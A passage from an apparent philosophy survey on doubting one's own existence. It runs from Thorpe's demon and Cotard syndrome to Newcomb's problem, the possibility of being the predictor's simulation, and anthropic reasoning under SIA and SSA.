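S1 relies on closure, the principle that a person who knows *p*, and knows that *p* is incompatible with *q*, knows that *q* is false. A man who knows that his keys are in his pocket, and knows that they cannot also be in the car, knows that they are not in the car. Similarly, someone who knows that she exists, and knows that she would not exist if the demon had done its work, knows that the demon has not done it. Some philosophers reject closure, but they would then reject the argument about hands as well.

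Most of the dispute concerns S2. To refute it, she would need a reason from experience or logic to think the scenario is false.

Experience does not seem to help, because the scenario is defined to include the same experiences. Thorpe appeals to David Hume's observation that when he looked inward he found perceptions of heat, cold, love or hatred, but never a self that was having them. If Hume was right, an experience of yellow could occur exactly as it does now but without an owner.

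One might object on logical grounds that a thought is by definition a state of somebody's mind, so there cannot be a thought without a thinker. Thorpe willingly drops the word "thought". He redescribes the scenario as one that contains beliefs and experiences that are not states of anyone's mind, and asks how she knows that hers are not like that. A critic could still insist that such things are obviously impossible, like a triangle with four sides. Thorpe replies that Lichtenberg and many Buddhists have believed in them, and that it is incredible that they were all as confused as somebody who believes in four-sided triangles. This does not establish that ownerless thoughts are possible, since intelligent people have believed impossible things, but S2 only requires that she cannot rule them out.

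Hume's own theory of the self poses a bigger problem. On the *bundle theory*, a self is only a collection of thoughts and experiences connected in the right way. A demon that preserved all the thoughts would then preserve all the selves too. It could not destroy a self while keeping its thoughts, just as it could not destroy a football team while keeping the players, the fixtures and everything else the team consists of.

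Thorpe therefore offers a second scenario, in which the demon leaves behind only a churning mess of random thoughts. For one moment, by chance, exactly the thoughts occur that she would have been having now. Most bundle theorists say that the thoughts in a self must cause one another in suitable ways, and random thoughts do not. Others require psychological links, such as coherence, but many of those links depend on a person's past, and these thoughts have no past. So on nearly every version of the bundle theory, there is no self at that moment. The exception would be a theory on which any thoughts that fit together for an instant make up a self, and Thorpe doubts that anyone holds it.

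He gives a similar answer to someone who believes that she is her brain and that there would be no thoughts without a brain. People learn about brains from science, and the sceptic has already questioned scientific knowledge. The original demon also destroys the brain, and few philosophers think this is a good reply to doubts about the external world.

The churning scenario has a problem that the simpler one does not. Working through S1, S2 and S3 takes longer than a moment. If her present thoughts are a momentary coincidence, then she did not consider S1 a minute ago and only seems to remember doing so. So the more seriously she takes the scenario, the less reason she has to trust the reasoning that led her to it. That is a reason to give it little credence, but it does not show that the scenario is false. Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, memories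 included, is just as hard to refute.

### How the replies fare

Thorpe seems to be right that the incorrigibility of "I exist" cannot show that anyone believes it. A belief is incorrigible if it must be true whenever anyone holds it. The obvious reply to S2 is that she has this belief, so it is true and the demon has not destroyed her. But in the demon's scenario the belief occurs and nobody holds it. Saying that *she* holds it assumes that there is such a person, which is like answering doubts about the external world by holding up a hand.

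A more sophisticated reply adds a rule, which many philosophers accept, that the concept "I" always refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs. If the rule holds and the thought "I exist" has occurred, then that thought has a thinker.

Thorpe's answer depends on how strictly one reads the rule. It may mean only that "I" refers to the thinker *if there is one*, in which case it does not prove that there is one. If the rule guarantees a thinker for every genuine "I"-thought, then she needs to know that hers is genuine, and in the demon's scenario it would not be. He compares the thought "this bottle is blue", which some philosophers say nobody can have unless there is a bottle in front of them. On their view, a man who hallucinates a bottle has some other thought, or only seems to have one. These philosophers do not claim that he can prove there is a bottle by examining his own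 mind, because he cannot tell from the inside whether he is seeing a bottle or hallucinating one.

Given this comparison, the defender of the cogito must still explain how a person can recognise a genuine "I"-thought. She might say that part of the experience of having the thought is that it is hers, and that the bottle case has nothing comparable. But this is a claim about experience, which a rule for using a word cannot establish, and Thorpe and Hume would deny it.

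The remaining objection is that the argument defeats itself. "I do not know that I exist" is a claim about me, and if it is true then I exist. Anyone who accepts S3 also seems to lose her justification for S2, because S2 is about what *she* does not know. Without S2 she has no argument for S3, so she can go back to believing that she exists, and then the argument starts again.

Thorpe concedes that perhaps nobody can rationally accept S3, but denies that this solves the problem. He compares the problem to the liar paradox, in which one can argue from plausible assumptions that the sentence "this sentence is false" is both true and false. No rational person can accept that conclusion, but pointing this out does not explain where the argument went wrong. Similarly, a critic of Thorpe still has to say which premise is false. The concession still matters, because it makes the argument a puzzle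 about how we know that we exist rather than a reason to conclude that we do not know it.

Thorpe's main claim is that if there is a serious problem about knowing the external world, there is an equally serious problem about knowing that one exists. Some philosophers say that a person knows she has hands because her belief could not easily have been false. They can say the same about her belief that she exists, and Thorpe does not object, since this treats the two beliefs alike. His argument concerns what a person knows, and it does not determine whether she should give the demon one chance in ten or one in a trillion. If she hardly ever thinks about the demon that takes away her hands, the argument gives her no reason to worry more about the one that takes away her self.

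In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Circular Ruins", a magician discovers that he is a character in somebody else's dream. *Descartes' foundation and Borges' ruins* (Leibowitz, 2024) takes the magician to be an appearance that does not exist, and concludes that a person can doubt her own existence by wondering whether she is in his position. *The Cogito, Dreamt Characters, and Unreal Existence* (Turp, 2023) replies that the magician is unreal, because he is illusory and depends on another mind, but that he still exists. If the magician really thinks, Turp seems to be right, because something in the dreamer's mind must be doing the thinking. If he thinks only in the story, then he, like Sherlock Holmes, is no counterexample to the claim that whatever thinks exists. Thorpe's scenario is harder to dismiss because it includes real thinking but no thinker.

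### Patients who doubt or deny that they exist

Some people come to doubt that they exist without philosophical arguments such as the one about Thorpe's demon. *Depersonalization* is a condition in which people feel detached from their bodies, emotions or thoughts. Mild episodes can follow a night without sleep. Severe forms can last for years, and some patients with them say they feel as if they did not exist. In the rarer *Cotard syndrome*, the feeling becomes a delusion. Patients deny that they have a heart or a stomach, or that they are alive. Billon cites a survey by Berrios and Luque of 100 Cotard cases, in which 69% of the patients denied their own existence.

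Billon uses these patients to investigate why everyone else is so certain that they exist. He compares three readings of the cogito. On the *empiricist* reading, the certainty comes from what conscious experience is like. Seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain, so a person cannot be mistaken about whether she is having an experience, and the experience normally also feels like *hers*. The other two readings are *rationalist* and do not rely on feelings. One is the reasoning based on Moore's paradox, on which a rational person who doubts that she is thinking will notice her doubt and realise that it is a thought. The other derives the certainty from the rule for "I". If "I" means "the thinker of this very thought", then "I exist" means "the thinker of this very thought exists", which looks impossible to deny.

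A robot with no experiences could use either kind of rationalist reasoning. It would need only what Billon calls minimal rationality, which is the ability to understand the words, follow ordinary deductions, and see what is wrong with "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". The readings therefore predict different things about anyone who is unsure, before doing any philosophy, whether she exists.

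| Source of the certainty | What should be abnormal in a person who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Experiences feel like one's own | Her experience |
| Doubting that one is thinking is itself thinking | Her reasoning or her grasp of the words |
| "I" means the thinker of this very thought | Her reasoning or her grasp of the words |

Billon argues that the patients reason normally about an abnormal experience. The evidence about reasoning is clearest for depersonalization. Two studies found that patients had much the same general intelligence, memory and attention as healthy people, with small differences on tasks that overloaded the senses. Patients also argue against their own impressions. In 1873 the physician Maurice Krishaber described a patient who had lost the notion of his own existence but said he never forgot that this was an illusion.

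Cotard patients do believe what they say, so it is harder to call them rational. Yet they often see the difficulty in their belief. Lætitia, a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, reasoned that she could not be dead, because her heart was beating, and could not be alive, because her person had disappeared. She found this more complicated than the Holy Trinity. Researchers have found that patients with delusions tend to draw conclusions from little evidence. But in sixty years they have not found convincing signs that these patients are worse at deduction than other people. Most of the patients studied had schizophrenia, so this is only indirect evidence about Cotard syndrome.

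The patients also seem to understand the words they use. Some who say that they are dead refuse food and ask for burial, as one might expect if they mean it. Some stand by what they said even after recovering. One woman, now well, still maintained that she had been a living dead. If she had been using the word wrongly, she would presumably have corrected herself.

When patients explain why they doubt that they exist, they usually mention a missing feeling. They say they lack a "feeling of 'I'" or that their pain might as well be somebody else's. One Cotard patient believed that she did not exist because she could not feel herself. Some stop using the first person, and one woman called herself "Madam Zero". Billon concludes that these patients' experiences have lost some or all of the quality that normally makes an experience feel like one's own.

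The philosopher George Graham has challenged this sort of account by asking how anyone can deny her own existence without noticing that she is the one denying it. Billon answers that the rationalist arguments apply only to someone who already thinks of herself as an "I". A patient can agree that whoever thinks "I am thinking" is right, and that no rational person believes the opposite, but still doubt that this concerns her. The rule for "I" does not help her either, because it presupposes that the thought has exactly one thinker. Some patients feel that their thoughts have none, and another said that his deliberations felt like those of "a public body or corporation", which is close to what Merlo's poliselfists believe.

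But Merlo stipulates that poliselfists, unlike patients, have the same kind of experience as everyone else. They refuse to say "I am thinking" because of a theory. So if poliselfists are possible, a person could lose her certainty without any change in what her experience is like. Billon can accept this, because he is explaining why people are certain before they theorise, and he sets aside people whose doubts come from philosophy. His account leaves open whether the certainty would survive a good argument against it.

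Billon acknowledges weaknesses in his evidence. His argument is an inference to the best explanation, and he allows that patients might be misdescribing their experiences or might be irrational in some subtle way. Many of the reports are more than a century old, and they describe states that the patients found almost impossible to put into words. One step in his argument about depersonalization is also doubtful. He argues that if it seems to a person that she does not exist, then she can conceive that she does not, and so can doubt that she does. But two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to somebody who has measured them and has no doubt that they are equal. Krishaber's patient may have been in a similar position. If so, it is unclear whether the patients whose rationality is best established doubt their existence, and the clearest cases of doubt are patients with delusions.

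Even if Billon is right about all of them, the patients show only that people can doubt or deny their own existence while otherwise reasoning normally, not that the doubt is justified. The absence of a feeling of "I" would be evidence that there is no "I" only if the feeling were a reliable sign of one. A dentist's patient whose jaw is numb does not conclude that the jaw is gone. The cases are also poor evidence for ownerless thoughts, because every Cotard patient in the literature existed and could talk to a doctor. They establish that an existing person can have thoughts that do not feel like her own.

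### What this doubt does to a choice

Some Cotard patients stop eating, so the conviction that one does not exist can affect what a person does. Whether it *should* affect what a rational person does is a separate question, and answering it does not require settling whether it is reasonable to doubt one's own existence.

Perhaps a person cannot doubt her existence while she is making a choice. In *The Practical Self*, the philosopher Anil Gomes argues that no experience or argument can establish that a person is the agent of her own thinking, but that anyone who sets out to settle what to think must have faith that she is. He models this on Kant's view that belief in God is a practical requirement. In *The Practical Self, and Practical Experience*, O'Brien (2026) objects that setting out to settle a question is already an act of thinking, so Gomes has assumed the agency he wanted to support.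 She also doubts the comparison with belief in God, because a rational person might have faith that God exists while declining to believe it, but it would be very odd for someone to have faith that she is the agent of her thinking and add that she does not believe it.

A chooser does not need to resolve this, because, as with the small doubt left over from the cogito, her decision usually comes out the same. Let *q* be her credence that she does not exist, *u* the value of that case, and U(*a*) the expected value of an act *a* if she does exist. If *q* and *u* are the same for every act, the overall value of *a* is

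V(*a*) = (1 − *q*)U(*a*) + *qu*.

The term *qu* cancels when she compares *a* with another act *b*, leaving

V(*a*) − V(*b*) = (1 − *q*)[U(*a*) − U(*b*)].

For any *q* below 1, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign. This holds for every pair of acts, so the whole ranking stays the same. If *q* is exactly 1, all the acts tie, and she has no reason to choose one over another.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an evidential decision theorist values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Suppose that she has been reading Thorpe and gives credence 0.1 to her own nonexistence, which is far more than he asks for. Measuring *u* in dollars too, she gets:

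- One-boxing: 0.9 × $990,000 + 0.1*u* = $891,000 + 0.1*u*
- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $11,000 + 0.1*u* = $9,900 + 0.1*u*

The doubt doesn't change what each theorist chooses, so they still disagree. For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing's advantage falls from $979,000 to $881,100, and the predictor's break-even accuracy stays at 50.05%. A functional decision theorist has the same figures and also still one-boxes. For a causal decision theorist without the doubt, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. The doubt reduces that advantage to 0.9 × $1,000 = $900, so he still takes both boxes.

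The result depends on *u* being the same for every act, but for the starving Cotard patient *u* varies. She thinks that she is dead but that her body is still there, and what happens to her body depends on whether she eats or asks for burial. Her mistake is a false belief, which no theory of choice would correct. Ordinary people are in a similar position when they make a will, since their choice affects what happens after they die.

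Even if *u* varies, it may not vary by enough to change the decision. With *q* = 0.1, the causal decision theorist would switch to one-boxing if it were worth over $9,000 more than two-boxing in the case where he does not exist. The evidential decision theorist would switch to two-boxing only if it were worth over $8,811,000 more in that case, because the difference in expected value between her two options is much larger to begin with.

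Thorpe's scenarios give neither of them a reason to switch. In the churning scenario nothing follows from a choice, so *u* is the same for all acts. In the simpler scenario the demon lets thinking carry on as it would have done, and a decision to one-box will usually lead to the delight of finding a million dollars, although the delight belongs to nobody. Perhaps ownerless delight is worthless, in which case *u* is again the same for all acts. If it has some value, then there will tend to be more of it after the choices that would have turned out better anyway. To take the simplest version, let the value of the ownerless case be *c* + *k*U(*a*), where *c* and *k* are constants and *k* is not negative. The overall value of the act is then

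V(*a*) = (1 − *q* + *qk*)U(*a*) + *qc*,

and since the factor in front of U(*a*) is still positive for any *q* below 1, the ranking is the same as before.

The derivation also fails if *q* depends on the act. If *q*ₐ is the probability that she does not exist given the act *a*, the difference between two acts contains the term (*q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ)*u*, which does not cancel, so she must ask how good or bad it would be not to exist. Thorpe's demon does not make *q* depend on the act, since it destroys selves regardless of what anyone would choose, but a creator who predicts people's choices before deciding whether to create those people might.

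## Not knowing whether one is the chooser or the predictor's simulation

Thorpe's demon gives a chooser no reason to change her choice, but the possibility that she is the predictor's simulation may. If the predictor is running her on a computer as a copy of the person in the room, her choice determines what goes into the opaque box.

### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an early version in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to a counsellor she disliked at summer camp. She counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and the words "candy bar", and gets 27. Because 27 is odd and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, she opens one box. A predictor who foresaw this would have to know about the camp. Any other memory or mood could also tip the decision, so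 Aaronson concludes that predicting it reliably is as hard as predicting anything else about her. He then defines a copy of her as anything that can predict her that well, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. She cannot tell whether she is the chooser or the copy by pinching herself, because the copy does the same.

The statistician Radford Neal had the idea before Aaronson, who believed it was new and asked his readers to correct him if it was not. In a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal says he wrote a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson dates his own idea to around 2002 and acknowledges that Neal reached a similar one independently.

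In 1979, David Lewis came close to the idea that a chooser might be the predictor's simulation. He wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand dollars would be to make a replica of him and watch what it did. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds it strange that writers could say this without noticing that they might be the replica.

### How the doubt changes the causal calculation

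Two-boxing no longer dominates for a causal decision theorist who might be the copy. The following table, adapted from Neal, shows how much money the person in the room ends up with.

| | She is the person; the copy took one box | She is the person; the copy took both | She is the copy; the person will take one box | She is the copy; the person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
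| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Let *p* be her credence that she is the copy. The expected gain from one-boxing is

*p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. So a causal decision theorist who takes the possibility even slightly seriously should one-box. She does not have to believe that her choice affects the past, since the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box.

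Neal sets *p* at 0.5, because there is one person and one copy and nothing in their experience distinguishes them. The gain is then $499,500 for a causal decision theorist and, with a nearly perfect predictor, almost $999,000 for an evidential one. The second figure is about twice as large because the evidential decision theorist also treats her choice as evidence that the other, person or copy, will choose the same way, while the causal decision theorist counts only what her own choice causes.

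The right value of *p* is less clear when the predictor is less reliable. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time, and model her as tossing a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she runs a copy of the chooser and bases her prediction on its choice. On one view, the chooser's credence in tails should stay at 1/2, because the chooser would face the boxes however the coin landed. Half of that credence goes to being the copy, so *p* is 1/4. On a rival view, the credence in tails should be 2/3, because tails produces two choosers and heads only one. Half of that again goes to being the copy, so *p* is 1/3.

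She one-boxes on either view, but the two views can give different recommendations if the predictor very rarely runs copies. On the first view, CDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.1%. On the second, the threshold is 50.05%, which is also the break-even point for EDT.

The calculation also changes if there are several copies. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three copies and follows the majority. If the other copies are certain to one-box, no single copy can change the result. A causal decision theorist who expects this will two-box, since she gains $1,000 if she is the person and loses nothing if she is a copy. But if they all reasoned this way, the opaque box would be empty. Neal calculates that the stable policy is for each to randomise independently, one-boxing with a probability of about 0.99983. On average, the person then gets eight cents more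 than if they all always one-boxed. This small gain shows that the person and her copies are not simply making one choice between them.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the predictor works by simulation. Readers of Aaronson's post objected that she only has to predict which boxes the chooser will take, and that this choice might depend on a small part of the brain. One added that if the argument became famous, she could just check whether the chooser had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson answered that the chooser could base the choice on any memory or feeling. That is true, but most people don't choose by counting letters, and a predictor could be right 99% of the time without predicting the choices of the few who do.

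The assumption is more plausible for a predictor who is almost never wrong. Neal considers an accuracy of about 99.99%, which he thinks would require foreseeing details such as whether the chooser's pencil breaks during a calculation. He doubts that anyone could predict a human that accurately, because quantum physics rules out copying the exact state of a brain without disturbing it. An AI on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to copy, though Neal treats that case as a separate problem.

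The copy must also have experiences, or the chooser could not be the copy. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Defenders of FDT have said that a chooser never knows whether she is the simulation. Some critics reject this because she knows that she is conscious, whereas we can stipulate that the simulation is not. Defenders answer that the simulation would then differ from her in a way that could affect the choice, so it would not reliably predict what she will do.

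That answer does not seem to work. A simulation without experiences could still go through the same steps as the chooser, produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I must be the person", and output two-boxing. The prediction would be correct, and the opaque box would be empty. The critics are right that *p* is zero if the chooser knows the simulation has no experiences. Neal agrees, and says that the chooser should then treat the simulation like any other method of prediction. But the critics stipulate that the simulation has no experiences, and a chooser in front of the boxes may have no assurance of that.

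Finally, the copy has to care about the person's money. The predictor will presumably switch the copy off once it has chosen, so the copy will never spend any of it. Critics of FDT point out that decision theorists usually assume a self-interested agent, and a self-interested copy would have no reason to enrich the person. The online post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here. If the copy is indifferent, the chooser's decision matters only if she is the person, and CDT recommends two-boxing again.

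Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal argues that it would be bizarre for the copy to be indifferent to the person, since it has almost the same thoughts and is never sure that it is not the person. He also doubts that it is coherent to care only about "me" in so narrow a sense, because a person changes from minute to minute, and anyone who cared that narrowly would have to stop caring about her own future. Someone could reject that comparison because a person will become her future self, but the copy will never become the person.

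However, the argument works even if the copy cares only a little about the person. If *p* is 0.5, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the copy cares more than a thousandth as much about the person's money as the person does. The problem disappears if the chooser was always going to give the money to charity, as Neal's 2006 paper suggests. So the argument should persuade a causal decision theorist with ordinary human concerns, but not one who cares only about what happens to her from now on.

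### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent Newcomb problem, CDT and EDT recommend two-boxing because the chooser can already see the million dollars. But a predictor who simulates her to learn what she would do in front of two full boxes will show the simulated copy two full boxes. The chooser may therefore be the copy, looking at simulated money, and if the copy takes both boxes, the predictor will leave the real large box empty.

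Suppose the person would take both boxes if she found the large one empty. If the chooser is the copy, one-boxing raises what the person gets from $1,000 to at least $1,000,000. If the chooser is the person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever *p* is above 1/1000, almost the same threshold as before.

In this version, *p* also depends on whether she is disposed to take one box or both. Suppose the predictor follows the copy's choice, except that an assistant fills the large box wrongly 1% of the time. If she is disposed to take both boxes, her copy always sees two full boxes, but the person sees them only 1% of the time. On seeing two full boxes, she should therefore be about 99% confident that she is the copy, and the more confident she is of this, the stronger her reason to take only one. If she is disposed to take one box, the copy always sees two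 full boxes and the person nearly always does, so *p* is close to 0.5. In both cases, *p* is far above the threshold.

If she finds the large box empty, she must be the person, because the copy only ever sees full boxes, and she should take the $1,000. A causal or evidential decision theorist who reasons like this makes the same choices as a functional decision theorist. The online post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares several ways the predictor might run the simulation, and also finds that uncertainty about whether one is the copy can lead to these choices.

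The conclusion depends on the copy and the person seeing the same things. An announcement that "you are the real person" does not help the chooser work out which one they are if the predictor also plays it to the copy. If the predictor plays it only to the person, a chooser who hears it can believe it, and a causal decision theorist will take both boxes.

### A predictor who runs no copy

Many predictors could be fairly accurate without simulating anyone. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the chooser doesn't know which. An evidential decision theorist values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, so she one-boxes. But these records have no point of view, so the chooser cannot wonder whether she is one of them. For a causal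 decision theorist, *p* is therefore zero, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, as in the original problem.

Neal concludes that CDT is right in both kinds of case. On his account, philosophers who find one-boxing obvious when the predictor is almost perfect have been responding to a situation in which CDT would also recommend it. This will not satisfy someone who also finds one-boxing obvious in the town, and the simulation argument does not show that she is wrong.

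Cooper and colleagues consider extending the argument to predictors who run no simulation. Perhaps a chooser should identify with anything certain to act as she does, including a bare prediction. This would help causal decision theorists who want to one-box, but it is hard to believe, because a card with "one box" written on it has no experiences, even if it matches her choice perfectly.

Cooper and colleagues show that even with this extension, the strategy can fail when a tiny change in the chooser's policy produces a sudden jump in the prediction. For example, a predictor might fill the box for people who are certain to one-box but leave it empty for anyone with the slightest chance of two-boxing. In some problems with such jumps, no reasonable credences about who one is will always make CDT compatible with the policy that looks best in advance.

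Standard statements of Newcomb's problem do not specify how the predictor works. Neal sets aside choosers who merely suspect a simulation, but the threshold applies to them too. Suppose a causal decision theorist has credence 0.01 that the predictor ran a conscious copy of her, and splits that credence equally between being the person and being the copy. Then *p*, her credence that she is the copy, is 0.005, about five times the threshold. If she would care about the person's money as a copy, she should one-box, even though she thinks there is probably no copy.

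### Why the copy exists too

The chooser divides her credence between two centred worlds, one centred on the person and one on the copy. Her credence in "I exist" is therefore still 1, but her credence in "I am in the room" is only 1 − *p*. If she is the copy, she may stop existing in the next few minutes, but she exists now.

The copy is wrong about some things, such as having walked into the building that morning. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that most beliefs of someone living in a perfect simulation would be true. The chooser can conclude "I exist" without accepting this claim, since the copy's belief that it exists would be true even if nearly all its other beliefs were false.

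The chooser and the predictor's simulation of her may be a single mind. Neal asks whether two computers running the same AI in identical surroundings would produce two conscious beings or one. If they would produce one, and the same is true of the chooser and a perfect copy, then she is in both places at once. Taking only the opaque box would both cause it to be filled and give up the $1,000, for a net gain of $999,000. She would have no doubt about which of the two she is, and no new reason to doubt that she exists.

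## Treating one's own existence as evidence

A chooser may know that the predictor runs a copy of her only if a coin lands tails. She may then consider tails more likely than heads, because tails produces more choosers. She seems to have learned something about the coin from her own existence, even though she never doubted that she existed.

### The prisoner who survives a firing squad

Pust (2007), in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation*, examines a story from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. Twelve expert marksmen fire twelve rounds each at a prisoner, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner laughs and says the misses need no explanation, because if the marksmen had hit him he would not be there to notice. Swinburne finds this remark absurd. He thinks the misses were either an extraordinary accident or planned, perhaps by someone who bribed the marksmen.

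Bayes' theorem gives the credence that a person should have in a hypothesis *H* after observing *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Let *H* be the hypothesis that the marksmen meant to miss, and *E* that the prisoner survives. Suppose that before the volley his credence in *H* was 0.01, and he thought marksmen trying to kill him had a one-in-a-million chance of all missing. Then P(*E*) is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.010001, and if he survives, his credence in *H* should rise to about 0.9999.

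The prisoner is right that he could never have observed his own death, and limits on what a person can observe sometimes matter. *Existential Bias* (Hansen, 2023) recalls the physicist Arthur Eddington's warning about a fisherman whose wide-meshed net catches only large fish. He cannot learn from the catch whether the lake also has small fish, because he would have pulled up large ones either way. The prisoner's case is different, because if the marksmen had meant to kill him, he would almost certainly have observed nothing at all.

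Pust agrees that the prisoner has evidence, but denies that it is the mere fact that he exists. The prisoner can tell that no bullet hit him. Even if he lost all his senses as the guns went off, and knew only that he was still conscious, he would have learned that he exists *after the volley*. A minute earlier, he could be certain that he existed and still doubt that he would survive. So the story shows that continued existence can be evidence, but leaves open whether existing at all can be.

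### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour noticed that Bayes' theorem has trouble with anything a person already knows. Suppose a detective finds mud on a carpet on Monday, and on Friday it occurs to her for the first time to suspect the gardener. The mud looks like evidence against him. But by Friday her credence that there is mud on the carpet is 1, and when P(*E*) = 1,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*H*),

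so conditioning on the mud changes nothing.

There are two common ways around this. The detective can use her credences from Sunday to ask how likely the mud was if the gardener was guilty, and how likely it was if he was not. Or she can ask what she would now believe if she had never noticed the mud.

Neither works for "I exist". Beauty was already certain on Sunday that she existed, and Pust argues that no rational person could have credences while unsure of their own existence. He calls this the *strong problem of old evidence*.

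Pust supports his claim with an argument about bets. If a woman's credence that she exists is only 0.99, she should think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if she does not exist at the time of the bet. She is certain to lose her dollar, but a certain loss does not always show that somebody is irrational. If water is necessarily H₂O, as many philosophers think, anyone who bets against it is bound to lose, but a bookmaker would need some chemistry to know this. He needs to know only that there is somebody to bet with to exploit the woman who doubts her own existence. Pust concludes that she could have discovered the flaw in her credences by reflection alone.

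### A prior that nobody ever held

The main answer to the problem is to reason from a *prior*, a set of credences that leaves out the evidence, and that gives one's own existence a probability below 1. The prior is hypothetical, so nobody needs ever to have held it.

An example in *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory* makes this look reasonable. A woman learns that her parents tossed a coin before they first had sex, and agreed to use birth control throughout their first year together if it landed heads. She was conceived during that year, and birth control would have made this twenty times less likely. She should surely think that the coin landed tails, with a credence of 20/21, or about 95%. This calculation requires the probability that she would exist given heads, but she has never had such a credence of her own, because she has always known that she exists. She can instead use the probability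 a bystander who knew her parents before she was born would have assigned, just as a woman born in 1995 can calculate with the probabilities of 1990.

Pust considers a more general version of this answer. Some philosophers distinguish how strongly a person believes a claim from how strongly the rest of what she knows supports it. The rest of what she knows might then support "I exist" to a degree below 1, even though she always believes it to degree 1. Pust replies that we call something evidence because a person who knows it should be more confident in a hypothesis than she would be if she did not know it. If she could not fail to know it, there is no second case to compare with the first. He quotes Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, who use priors of this kind and admit that they "are ones we literally could never have had".

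The example of the parents does not refute Pust, because the woman can manage without a prior for her own existence. The bystander could learn that the couple had a child that year, which supports tails as strongly as her existence does. The woman also knows this fact and can treat it as ordinary old evidence. Pust's objection is harder to avoid in a case where no public fact provides the same support.

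### Two rules and one coin

Suppose a creator tosses a fair coin. He makes one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a room that looks like all the others, and knows how the experiment works. What credence in tails should a woman who wakes in one of the rooms have?

On the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she should favour worlds that contain more people she might be. She multiplies the prior probability of each world by *n*, the number of people in it who have the same evidence as she does, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Her credence in tails is therefore

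(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 10/11.

On the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random draw from the people who exist. She multiplies the prior probability of each world by *n*/*r*, where *r* is the number of people in the *reference class*, the group she is drawn from. This fraction is 1/1 on heads and 10/10 on tails, so her credence in tails stays at 1/2.

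The rules also differ on what she should believe if she then learns that she is in room 1, which the creator fills whether the coin lands heads or tails.

| | Credence in tails | Credence in being a particular one of the ten people on tails | Credence in tails after learning that she is in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/11 |

A follower of SSA reasons like a bystander outside the rooms who hears only that the creator has made somebody. He would have heard this whether the coin landed heads or tails, so his probability for tails stays at 1/2. A follower of SIA reasons like a bystander who has picked a name from a long list of people whom the creator might make, and then hears that this person is in one of the rooms. If the creator chooses from the list at random, that person was ten times more likely to be there on tails, so this bystander's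 probability for tails rises to 10/11. Pust objects that the woman was never in either bystander's position.

Both rules divide the credence in tails equally among the ten people, but philosophers dispute whether this is right. According to some theories in physics, random fluctuations occasionally assemble a *Boltzmann brain*, which has false memories and only a few moments of experience. If the universe contains far more of these brains than ordinary people with the same experiences, anyone who divides her credence equally should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider views that allow her to give more credence to some of the positions she might occupy than to others. They find that these views lead to puzzles of their own, including about how far to trust objective chances.

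### What each rule costs

Suppose that observations support two theories of the universe equally. Under the first, there are a trillion people; under the second, there are a trillion trillion. We cannot tell which of these people we are. A follower of SIA should then be a trillion times more confident in the second theory. If an experiment then favours the first theory by a thousand to one, he should still prefer the second by a billion to one. Critics call this reasoning presumptuous, but Hansen accepts it.

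SSA has consequences that are at least as odd. Suppose the creator makes the person in room 1, tells her which room she is in, and only then tosses the fair coin. If it lands tails, he will make nine more people. Before the toss, SSA implies that her credence in heads should be 10/11. If the creator plans to make a million more people instead of nine, she should be almost certain of heads. Under SIA, her credence is 1/2 in either case.

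A follower of SSA also has to decide who belongs in the draw. Suppose that on heads the creator makes one person and nine chimpanzees, and on tails he makes ten people. If the woman counts the chimpanzees, then on heads she had a one in ten chance of being a person, so her credence in tails should be 10/11. If she leaves them out, it should be 1/2. It is hard to see what could make either choice correct. On SIA her credence should be 10/11 either way, because no chimpanzee has her evidence.

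The rules agree in some important cases. Life would have been impossible if certain physical constants had been slightly different, and some philosophers take this as evidence that there are many universes with different constants. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021) shows that the leading rules support this inference, at least in an idealised setting. Pust rejects simple versions of the argument for the same reason as before. If a person assumes that she could not exist unless the constants allowed for life, she must already be certain that they do.

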